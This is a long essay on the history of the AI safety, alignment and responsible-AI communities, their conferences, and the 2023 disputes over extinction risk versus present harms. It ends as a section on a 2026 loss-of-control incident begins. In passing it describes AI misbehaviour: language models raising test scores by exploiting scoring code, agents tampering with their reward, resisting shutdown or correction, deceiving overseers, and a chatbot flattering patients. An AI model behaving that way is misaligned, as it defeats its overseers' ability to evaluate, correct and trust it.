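The vase example represents a much larger fear, which Wang finds in a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that people wrongly expect a powerful AI to have human motives, when it could destroy them out of indifference. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and stop people from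 switching it off. On this view, a small mistake in the goal could kill everyone.

The example of a robot knocking over a vase follows the same logic as Bostrom's argument about superintelligence, with lower stakes. Amodei and colleagues cite his book on the danger of giving superintelligent agents the wrong objectives, but say that one can discuss accidents without such extreme scenarios, which invite speculation. They also borrowed from the literature on superintelligence, crediting an informal treatment of side effects by Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked. They note that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute had already studied "wireheading", in which an agent tampers with its own reward.

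*"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, a post by the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, explains the adoption of "AI safety" around 2015 as an effort to make work on existential risk respectable. Krueger gives *Concrete Problems* as an example, and had given detailed feedback on the paper. Other records fit this timing. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls a landmark, promoted the safe and beneficial development of AI, and 8,600 people signed an open letter on research priorities that year. Concern about existential risk also had little respectability at the time. Conn watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016 and often heard researchers insist on discussing only short-term issues. Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese technology company Baidu, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation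 on Mars.

Amodei described his motives differently. He told Conn that his interest began with speech recognisers that worked well on unaccented American speech but badly on other accents, and grew when Google's photo software labelled people of colour as gorillas. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but believed that machine-learning researchers should for now stick to existing kinds of system. He wanted to work in a "middle space" between scattered technical papers and visions of the far future. Conn worked for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, so Amodei had little reason to hide graver fears from that audience.

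The announcement by co-author Olah (2016), *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, fits Krueger's account better because it called the five problems "minor issues today, but important to address for future systems". The paper's acknowledgements thank Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, philosophers in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported work on existential risk. Another co-author, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute. The paper says that public discussions already often used "AI safety" for this kind of work.

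There is therefore good evidence that researchers widened the term, but the claim about why they did so rests mostly on Krueger's testimony. Only some researchers adopted the wider meaning. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* called *Concrete Problems* a landmark but, in the same passage, still defined AI safety as work on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can. Krueger reported in a 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI alignment" had become the more popular name for technical work on existential risk.

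### A study of the field's epistemic culture

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, a study of how the AI safety community formed and what kept it going. An epistemic culture is the habits by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to believe. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as ethnography, based on observing web forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. This is a reasonable way to learn how a community recruits and persuades people, but it does not reliably show how many alignment researchers hold a given belief. Ahmed has since begun interviewing alignment researchers.

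The Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025) lists the four field-building practices that the study describes: online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. Community-building happens through career advice as well as forums. Forecasters estimate when advanced AI will arrive, which *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) also describes as typical of the field. These practices reinforce one another. The study opens with an imagined computer-science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, works on language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers on the forums in their spare time.

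Ahmed and colleagues worry that such a close-knit community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that it could become a monoculture with more influence on policy than its size warrants. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that they chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field heavily. Some computer-science professors used his foundation's grants to take a semester off from teaching without asking what ideas motivated the funding. She had also seen people on the forums suggest not mentioning a project's connection to effective altruism. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that about a fifth of the people on *TIME* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field, and that readers may mistake their views for a consensus.

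The study also came out of a fairly close circle. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Jenna Burrell, one of the editors, told Hendrix that the issue collected work on power that was hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed one another's papers. This doesn't undermine what Ahmed and colleagues observed on public forums, but a sceptical reviewer from the alignment community might have asked harder questions about how typical those observations were.

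People working on AI safety have partly conceded the point. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* accepts that a monoculture is a danger and proposes a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials publicly, so that outsiders could check claims without having to trust the researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own institutions, but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *From paperclips to bombs*, a post on LessWrong, offers some evidence against the charge that the community is closed-minded. It applied a text classifier to the community's discussions and found a shift towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and a smaller one after GPT-4. Most authors wrote about the whole range of risks, and the community did not split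 into camps. Its members evidently respond to events, although one would also expect members of a monoculture to change their views together.

### Testing the agenda against real accidents

A different criticism concerns the five problems themselves. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) matched three of them with systems that companies had deployed. The short workshop paper appeared online in 2024, but its references stop at 2020, well before ChatGPT.

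Raji and Dobbe illustrate safe exploration with self-driving cars, whose makers collect training data on public roads. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a system for reviewing operators' behavior but rarely used it, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". The other crash happened in Florida in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any moment, a property that alignment researchers call safe interruptibility, but was not prepared to act. The board named over-reliance on automation among the causes. Both systems had the safety feature a careful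 designer would have specified, but the people who were supposed to use it did not. This is the best evidence in the paper, and Raji and Dobbe point out that researchers on human-machine interaction had studied the problem since at least 1997.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects, the Netflix case, is less convincing. Netflix ran a public competition to improve its recommendations and exposed customers' private viewing records in the process, which led to a class-action lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe argue that what benefits the owner of a system can harm other people, sometimes with the owner's knowledge. They add harms that come before a model does anything, such as low pay for the workers who label its data. An alignment researcher could object that Netflix's management, not its recommendation software, exposed the records, and that Amodei and colleagues had listed privacy as a separate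 problem. Both points are true, but they also confirm that a definition based on the designer's intent leaves out harms the designer knows about and accepts.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate the problem of scalable oversight with IBM's Watson, on which the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from patients' records, so it learned from published guidelines and journal articles instead. Its advice was often too general to be useful, and the project ended before any doctor relied on it for a real patient. Raji and Dobbe also blame Watson's inability to adapt to a new cancer drug, approved on results from only 55 patients. But they date that breakthrough to 2018, a year after the publication of the article they cite on the end of the Houston project.

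They conclude that investigators rarely attribute such failures to a technical malfunction alone. They think safety researchers should begin with accidents that have happened, look at mistakes in building and maintaining systems, and give the people affected a say in what counts as safe.

Alignment researchers can reply that Amodei and colleagues never presented their methods as a complete safety programme, and wrote that work on side effects would not replace extensive testing or careful thought about how each deployed system might fail. They can also point out that both crashes began with a failure of perception. A car that recognised that the scene was unfamiliar and slowed down would have depended less on its driver. Building systems that respond safely to unfamiliar conditions is the problem of distributional shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine.

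They also did not examine reward hacking, where the agenda has a particularly good record. In 2016 the examples came mainly from toy worlds, video games and odd laboratory results. By 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, was reporting that publicly released language models sometimes raised their scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring code instead of doing the work. Researchers who had waited for real accidents would have started on this problem years later. The Uber case is still a valid objection, however. Better software might have saved the woman in Tempe, but Uber would still have been testing cars on public roads while its managers neglected to check on the operators.

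### Proposals to import system safety

Dobbe's remedy was system safety, the discipline that Leveson had helped to build. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Dobbe drew seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work, starting from the view that no choice of model or algorithm alone can make a system safe. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), Dobbe applied the same view to the International AI Safety Report, a review, supported by many governments, of the risks of general-purpose AI, and found its framing too technical.

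For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, presented at CHI in 2023, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 industry practitioners about their first reactions to two methods from safety engineering. In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts go through a system part by part and work out how each part could fail and what would follow. In system-theoretic process analysis, which comes from Leveson, they draw the system as a set of human and automatic controllers, then identify which of the controllers' actions would be dangerous and what information the controllers would need to avoid them. This second method can therefore reveal a hazard even when every part works as designed. An analyst who applied it to Uber's test cars would include the managers in the diagram along with the operator and the software, and would ask what made sure that the managers looked at the information they had.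 The practitioners thought that both methods could give structure to their work on social and ethical risks, but expected them to be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. The interviews did not test whether either method prevents harm.

System safety also has limits when applied to machine learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says that some general software safety engineering carries over to AI, but that developers cannot rely on it alone. An analyst has to know roughly what a component might do, but developers do not specify a large neural network's behaviour in advance. Meanwhile, the technical agenda has moved some way towards its critics. In 2022 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published a survey of open safety problems in machine learning that included how to monitor deployed systems and how those systems affect society more widely.

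## Separate conferences: FAccT, AIES and the alignment workshops

*Concrete Problems* came out as a preprint, a paper posted online without peer review, and Raji and Dobbe answered it in a short workshop paper. Neither went through a main conference. Where researchers publish affects what "safety" means, because the organisers of a conference or journal decide what counts as a contribution. They list the topics they want in a call for papers, choose the reviewers and tell them what evidence to expect. A study of patients misreading the clinic's chatbot may impress reviewers who run experiments with users but seem to lack a result to reviewers who want a theorem. Researchers soon learn which venues will accept their work and write later papers to suit them.

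Responsible AI researchers gained two conferences of their own in 2018, FAccT and AIES. HCI researchers already had several, and alignment researchers continued to publish mostly in workshops, preprints and online forums.

### From the FAT/ML workshop to FAccT

FAccT, the best-known conference on responsible AI, grew out of a 2014 workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS, the large machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. A White House report had warned that year that decisions based on big data could discriminate even when nobody intended it. In the workshop's description, NeurIPS's *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, the organisers responded to that warning with technical questions: how a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, could stay accurate without discriminating, which mathematical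 definitions of fairness were meaningful, and how to test whether existing classifiers complied with a policy.

Sister workshops on recommender systems, language processing and data transparency followed. Their success led to a conference called FAT\*, held at New York University's law school in February 2018. In *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, Benthall explains the asterisk as a programmer's wildcard, meaning that the conference covered more than machine learning. The organisers expected more than 450 people for only 17 peer-reviewed papers, according to an ACM FAccT press release. One best-paper award went to a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fair. The other went to a case study of software that helps staff screen calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

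The conference joined ACM in 2019 and took the name FAccT after its 2020 meeting. The 2020 organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities, as an attendee describes in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (2020). They also started sessions called CRAFT, in which participants criticise the field's blind spots.

The leadership had set the conference's limits a year earlier in ACM FAccT's *Strategic Plan* (2019). They wanted a "big tent" that would admit work on almost any computer system, method or social problem, provided the problem was "realistic over the near-term" and not "purely hypothetical". The plan does not mention alignment, and the rule would equally exclude a paper about a hypothetical form of discrimination. In practice it affected alignment researchers more, because many of the systems they worried about did not exist in 2019.

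### AIES and its mixed programme

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) also first met in February 2018, but its organisers chose a different scope. AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, founded it with ACM. ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017) announced it the previous September. The first call for papers, AIES's *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" alongside fairness and the effect of AI on jobs.

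AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) lists the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute among the conference's sponsors. Stuart Russell, a prominent advocate of alignment research, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, served on the programme committee. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The next morning, Ryan Carey presented a paper on how a machine that learns its goals from a person might still resist correction. The next session in the same room was about bias and fairness. Registration sold out at over 300 people, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018).

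AIES is therefore evidence that safety and ethics researchers sometimes shared a venue, but it is weaker evidence that they worked together. Each session ended with a 20-minute panel of its own speakers, so Carey would have answered questions alongside other authors on value alignment, and the fairness researchers alongside one another. AIES also complicates later attempts to measure the gap between the two fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put all the AIES proceedings in their ethics collection, so Carey's paper on value alignment counts as ethics.

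### HCI's conferences and alignment's workshops

HCI researchers had less need of a new conference because CHI, CSCW (computer-supported cooperative work) and IUI (intelligent user interfaces) all existed before 2000. Shneiderman, Maes, Horvitz and later Rismani and colleagues presented at CHI. Someone who found that people trusted a system too much could publish at these conferences, where reviewers already valued experiments with users, but few alignment researchers had a professional reason to attend them.

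Alignment researchers relied on the general AI conferences. AAAI and IJCAI began hosting yearly safety workshops in 2019, and NeurIPS hosted machine-learning safety workshops between 2022 and 2024. Workshops commonly accept short or unfinished papers, and many do not count as formal publication. SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning that first met in 2023, publishes reviewed papers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* treats SaTML, AIES and FAccT as the three conferences specific to ethics and safety. But SaTML comes out of computer security, where the usual danger is a person attacking a model, while alignment researchers worry more about a model that pursues the wrong goal without being attacked.

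A separate series of Alignment Workshops began in 2023. *Converging technical expertise to tackle AI Alignment*, the series page of the research organisation FAR.AI, lists meetings in cities including New Orleans, Vienna, Singapore and London. The San Diego meeting took place just before NeurIPS in December 2025, with speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The stated aim, repeated in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, is to understand and reduce the risks of artificial general intelligence. The meetings consist largely of talks and discussion, which help researchers get to know one another but leave outsiders little to cite.

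Much of the writing on alignment appeared elsewhere, in reports from AI laboratories, arXiv preprints, and posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 with 50 to 100 members. Only members could post there directly, but they could also promote good LessWrong posts to the Forum. Everything they posted on the Forum also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone could comment. The Forum's founders considered this a faster and more thorough form of peer review than a conference or journal could offer.

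The table gives the main dates. Those for FAccT's early proceedings agree with dblp, an index of computer-science publications.

| Date | Event | Main community |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | FAT/ML workshop at NIPS | Responsible AI |
| February 2018 | First AIES, New Orleans | Responsible AI, with some alignment |
| February 2018 | First FAT\*, New York | Responsible AI |
| 2018 | Alignment Forum opens | Alignment |
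| 2019 | FAT\* joins ACM; yearly safety workshops begin at AAAI and IJCAI | Responsible AI; alignment and safety engineering |
| 2020 | FAT\* becomes FAccT | Responsible AI |
| 2023 | First SaTML; first Alignment Workshop | Computer security; alignment |
| February–March 2025 | AAAI's first special track on alignment | Alignment |
| 2025 | ODYSSEY conference, with reviewed proceedings | Alignment |
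| March 2026 | Announcement of the *Alignment Journal* | Alignment |
| June 2026 | Ninth FAccT, Montréal | Responsible AI, with some HCI |
| October 2026 | Ninth AIES | Responsible AI, with some alignment |

### Why alignment had no conference of its own

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wrote in 2026 that no peer-reviewed conference dealt exclusively with AI safety, which is nearly right. In 2024 AAAI announced that its next conference would include a special track on alignment, with reviewed papers in the proceedings, but the track was only one part of that conference. ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment, also produced reviewed proceedings on a small scale. Its organisers offered reviewers up to $500 a paper.

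Some of the people behind ODYSSEY then founded the *Alignment Journal*. In their April 2026 plan for it, they wrote that established journals were slow and used reviewers who often did not know the alignment literature. They said machine-learning conferences were faster but favoured short-term gains in model capabilities over conceptual understanding, and often had no place for work outside conventional computer science. The founders had an interest in finding fault with competitors, but their complaint fits the history, since an argument about a machine nobody has built cannot improve a score on a standard test. Many alignment researchers also worked at companies and nonprofits, where careers probably depend less on journal articles than they do at universities.

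Work published outside journals appeared quickly and was free to read. A forum post can draw informed objections within hours. By comparison, papers for FAccT's 2026 conference were due by 13 January, and those sent back for revision received a final decision on 15 April. *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (ACM FAccT, 2026), by the programme chairs, calls even that timetable compressed. Forums were also open to half-formed ideas and to people without a university post.

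But the *Alignment Journal*'s founders observe that deep expert review on forums is often missing for all but the most popular work, and that outsiders cannot easily tell which posts an expert has checked. In their first announcement of the journal, they describe forums and preprint servers as generally giving up quality certification and institutional legitimacy. Forum posts are also easy to miss in database searches. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out of their collection because posts usually lack usable metadata, and *Mind the Gap!* excluded preprints as well. An HCI researcher who searches ACM's library for work on supervising AI will find CHI papers but no LessWrong posts.

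It is hard to say how many citations were lost because of this. *Concrete Problems* became a landmark without appearing at a conference, but most of its authors worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, so readers had reasons to trust them without peer review. The loss was probably greater for unknown authors, whom peer review helps most.

### What responsible AI gained and lost

The responsible-AI community set up its own conferences and so gained reviewers who could judge its work. At FAccT, authors name the focus areas their paper belongs to, and the organisers use these to choose reviewers. ACM FAccT (2026) promises in its author guide that reviewers will apply the scholarly criteria of the paper's own area, so a legal scholar does not need to satisfy a machine-learning reviewer. Authors can also publish only an abstract in the proceedings, which leaves them free to send the full paper to a law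 review or a journal in their own discipline. In its CRAFT sessions, FAccT welcomes forms of inquiry that academic venues often exclude.

In 2026, FAccT accepted 325 of 985 submissions. The largest group, 115 papers, was mainly about evaluating systems, and another 78 were about people's experiences and interactions with them, the area that includes HCI. Forty dealt mainly with power and practice, 30 with law and policy, and 30 with questions of value. Only 32, about a tenth, were mainly about designing, developing or deploying systems, which had been the chief concern of the 2014 workshop. Papers in the other groups could still have technical content, since an audit can be as technical as a new algorithm.

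The programme chairs quoted in ACM FAccT (2025) and their successors in 2026 both said that judging papers consistently across disciplines remained a challenge. The 2026 chairs had 640 reviewers for nearly 2,800 reviews, and some authors could not understand why an area chair had rejected a paper that the reviewers had scored well.

The larger risk was isolation from the people who build AI systems. FAccT's founders anticipated this, and the last goal in their 2019 plan is to "avoid being an island" by keeping the rest of computer science engaged with their work. A researcher training language models could hardly miss a fairness workshop at NIPS, but had to make a separate trip to attend FAccT. Some AI companies stayed connected to the conference by funding it. ACM's *World's Leading AI Ethics Experts Gather in Athens* lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft among FAccT's supporters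 in 2025, which is in some tension with another goal in the plan, that the conference be beholden to no one.

Responsible AI's move to separate conferences was also only partial. *Mind the Gap!* counts 2,959 papers purely about ethics at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, while FAccT and AIES together published 1,770 papers of any kind from 2018 to mid-2025. Even allowing for differences between the two counts, roughly a thousand ethics papers must have appeared elsewhere, most of them probably at machine learning and language processing conferences. Separate conferences therefore cannot by themselves explain why responsible AI researchers seldom write papers with alignment researchers.

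### What the calls for papers accept

The conferences' lists of topics have since grown more alike. By October 2024, FAccT's organisers were describing their subject as "responsible, safe, ethical, and trustworthy computing" (ACM FAccT, *Announcing the FAccT 2025 Call for Papers*, 2024). Their call for the 2027 conference invites work on value alignment and on sociotechnical approaches to AI safety. AIES's 2026 call, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, lists scalable oversight alongside worker surveillance and the refusal of AI. On the alignment side, the organisers of AAAI's 2026 alignment track (2025) asked how the people affected by AI systems could help choose the values those systems follow. NeurIPS accepted a position paper in 2025 on aligning people with AI as well as AI with people, and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now runs a conference meant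 for both communities.

The venues differ in what an author must show. The clinic's chatbot told a woman having a heart attack that she had strained a muscle, and each of its three failures would lead to a different paper.

A study of why a user believed an AI system's answer would suit CHI, which is devoted to research on how people use computers. It would also suit ACM FAccT, whose 2027 call lists inappropriate reliance and over-trust. Reviewers for the AAAI track might accept it, because the organisers wanted "human-centered approaches" to evaluation. But those reviewers had to ask whether a paper addressed a problem central to safe and secure AI aligned with human values, and whether it placed itself within the field of alignment. To meet the second requirement, an HCI researcher would first have to learn another community's literature. The *Alignment Journal* would probably not review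 the paper, because its editors said when they announced its scope in summer 2026 that they were currently unlikely to consider work on human-AI interaction.

An audit showing that the chatbot misjudges women's symptoms more often than men's is standard FAccT material. An author could submit it to the AAAI track as a question about whose preferences the model learned, or as one about governance, which in that track includes the fair distribution of risks. The journal's editors put ethics and societal impacts on the same list as human-AI interaction, and they also reject model evaluations that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance.

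The chatbot's habit of reassuring people because they rewarded it for doing so would interest all three venues. FAccT's organisers would want deep engagement with the people involved, such as the raters and patients, and AAAI's reviewers would look for a novel method or analysis that is sufficiently evaluated. The journal's editors want a claim that would still matter if the model and dataset disappeared. A proof that training on approval produces flattery whenever raters cannot check the answers might meet that standard, but showing that one clinic's chatbot flatters patients would not.

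The positions reverse for a harm that has not happened, such as a future system deceiving its overseers and resisting correction. The journal exists to address superintelligent AI, and the AAAI track lists superintelligence as a topic. FAccT's call still excludes "purely hypothetical concerns", in nearly the same words as in 2019. That exclusion covers less than it used to. For example, reward hacking now occurs in released language models, so a paper on how it affects their users would not be excluded.

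The *Alignment Journal* has these limits even though people involved in it know the other venues. Vincent Conitzer, an adviser, sat on the AIES steering committee in 2018, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a senior editor, co-chaired AAAI's 2026 alignment track, which had a broader list of topics. The journal's founders say its scope reflects the current editors' expertise and may widen as the board grows. They began by inviting submissions from selected authors and planned to open them to everyone in October 2026.

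## The 2023 open letter and the dispute over who works on AI safety

Until 2023, researchers argued about what counts as AI safety mostly in papers and at conferences. That year the argument reached newspapers and heads of government. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and released GPT-4 the following March, and governments were starting to fund AI safety and choose whom to consult about it. Gieryn's three forms of boundary work (expansion, expulsion and the protection of autonomy) all help explain the statements made that year, though some statements fit more than one form.

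### The pause letter and its critics

In *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute (2023) asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. The Institute warned of propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. The letter has collected 31,810 signatures.

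The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter mainly sought to give outside experts authority over work that AI companies had controlled. The companies had been deciding for themselves what to train, and the institute wanted outside experts to help write the safety rules for that work and to audit them. The letter also drew on the authority of responsible-AI research. It cited 12 works, in alphabetical order, as evidence that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. The first was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell about the harms of ever-larger language models. The second was Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

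The four rejected this use of their work. In a reply on 31 March, which Fox Business quoted in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, and noted that they had proposed them in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. The summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, attributes harm to people and corporations that deploy automated systems and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

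The critics' reply mainly treated powerful digital minds as hype to be kept out of policy, much as Edinburgh's anatomists had treated phrenology. The critics also questioned the institute's motives. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had been the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had co-founded OpenAI and left it on bad terms. These connections are a reason to examine the letter's proposals closely, but they don't affect whether a powerful system could escape control.

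On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. This was also expansion, because it ranked AI among the most serious matters of state.

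Critics saw the warning as a way for companies to protect their autonomy, since a company that warns about a future machine may escape questions about the product it sells today. Alex Hanna and Bender argued in Scientific American that the real threat was wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft. The self-interest explanation fits the executives better than it fits Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak about the dangers. Even for the executives it is incomplete, because calling for their own product to be treated like nuclear war also invites regulation.

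Some people refused to take a side. Gebru signed a statement on present harms published by FAccT, as did two researchers from the safety side, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Manheim. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House, also signed. She wrote that present harms and "uncertain hazards" both needed urgent attention, VentureBeat reported in *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*.

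### Harris's question

The day before she attended the British government's AI Safety Summit in early November, US Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech at the American embassy in London. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity, but that other threats already felt existential to the people they affected. She gave the examples of an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father wrongly jailed because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether these harms were not existential for the man, the woman, and the father's family. She then defined AI safety as dealing with "the full spectrum of AI risk".

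Wang reads the question as a challenge to the summit's focus on extinction. It was a clever example of what Gieryn calls expansion, because Harris took over her opponents' strongest word instead of disputing it. She announced the US AI Safety Institute in the same speech, so her definition came with an institution.

The wider definition drew objections from opposite directions. Others applauded Harris for mentioning current harms, but Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that she still tied policy firmly to the idea of "safe AI". Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund wanted to keep the definition narrow. He told Semafor, for its article *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, that mixing existential risk with the diversity of generated pictures was a "purposeful confusion of terms".

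### Whether talk of extinction takes resources from present harms

These exchanges rested on the argument that attention and money are limited, and that politicians and funders drawn to the more gripping story of extinction will therefore do less about problems such as a faulty benefits system. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said in October 2023 that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

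Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*, argued that interest in extinction need not distract from AI's current harms, even if attention is limited. It might instead draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or make people more curious about AI's other harms. Evidence is needed to determine which of these happens.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how these narratives affect public opinion. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes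 and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would cover different subjects but be written in the same way.

Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the headlines also raised the rating for immediate harms by 0.18 points. The result most favourable to the distraction argument came from the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The larger third experiment did not replicate this result and found a 0.11-point increase, too small to distinguish from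 chance. People in that experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones. Her caution is right, because respondents could give every risk the top rating, while a foundation has to divide a limited budget among its applicants. The experimenters also asked everyone about immediate harms, which a distracted parliament would never discuss. And respondents saw only a few headlines, far less than people see in a year of news.

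The public seems to respond better to messages about present harms than to warnings of extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They think warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise people for long. On that evidence, campaigners who fear extinction could help their own cause by talking about present harms as well. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter that asked for US laws against both present harms and extinction risks.

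Grunewald provides the best evidence on funding, but it is thin. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the spring's warnings, it gave $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much a year. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Harris announced in London that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to causes such as workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Nobody knows what these funders would have given without the extinction statement, and grants can take many months to decide. Grunewald also discloses that he works in AI governance, closer to the extinction side.

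The evidence on policy is mixed. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 covered present harms as well as larger dangers, but at the British summit, three of the four roundtables on risk concerned subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with those harms. This division of labour is reasonable only if those bodies and governments do deal with them.

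Distraction from current harms may have done the most damage inside companies. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, observed that large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harm from current systems. The cuts did not necessarily fund the safety work, since companies also cut staff for ordinary commercial reasons. But Buolamwini feared this kind of trade-off, which no survey of the public could detect.

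### What an engineer can do with a structural critique

Technical researchers also complain, more often by implication than in print, that criticism of power, labour or corporate motives gives engineers nothing to build. The *Alignment Journal* excludes most work on societal impacts from its scope, which has a similar effect, whatever the editors' reasons.

The complaint is fair about some demands. No change to a model will improve the contracts of the people who label its data, and DAIR's statement leaves that job to regulators, who can act on it. Other criticisms can be addressed through engineering, such as watermarking. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic addressed another, the question of who chooses a model's values, at a Stanford workshop that Lazar helped to organise in autumn 2023. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society,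 reports that Ganguli presented a model trained on rules gathered from the public. It did modestly better on tests of bias than one trained on rules that researchers had written.

### The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In 2023, calling loss of control speculative was reasonable because the machines that people feared did not exist. *Big bang, low bar* quotes *Nature*'s editors, who wanted serious discussion of "actual risks" instead. One form of loss of control has since occurred, in July 2026.

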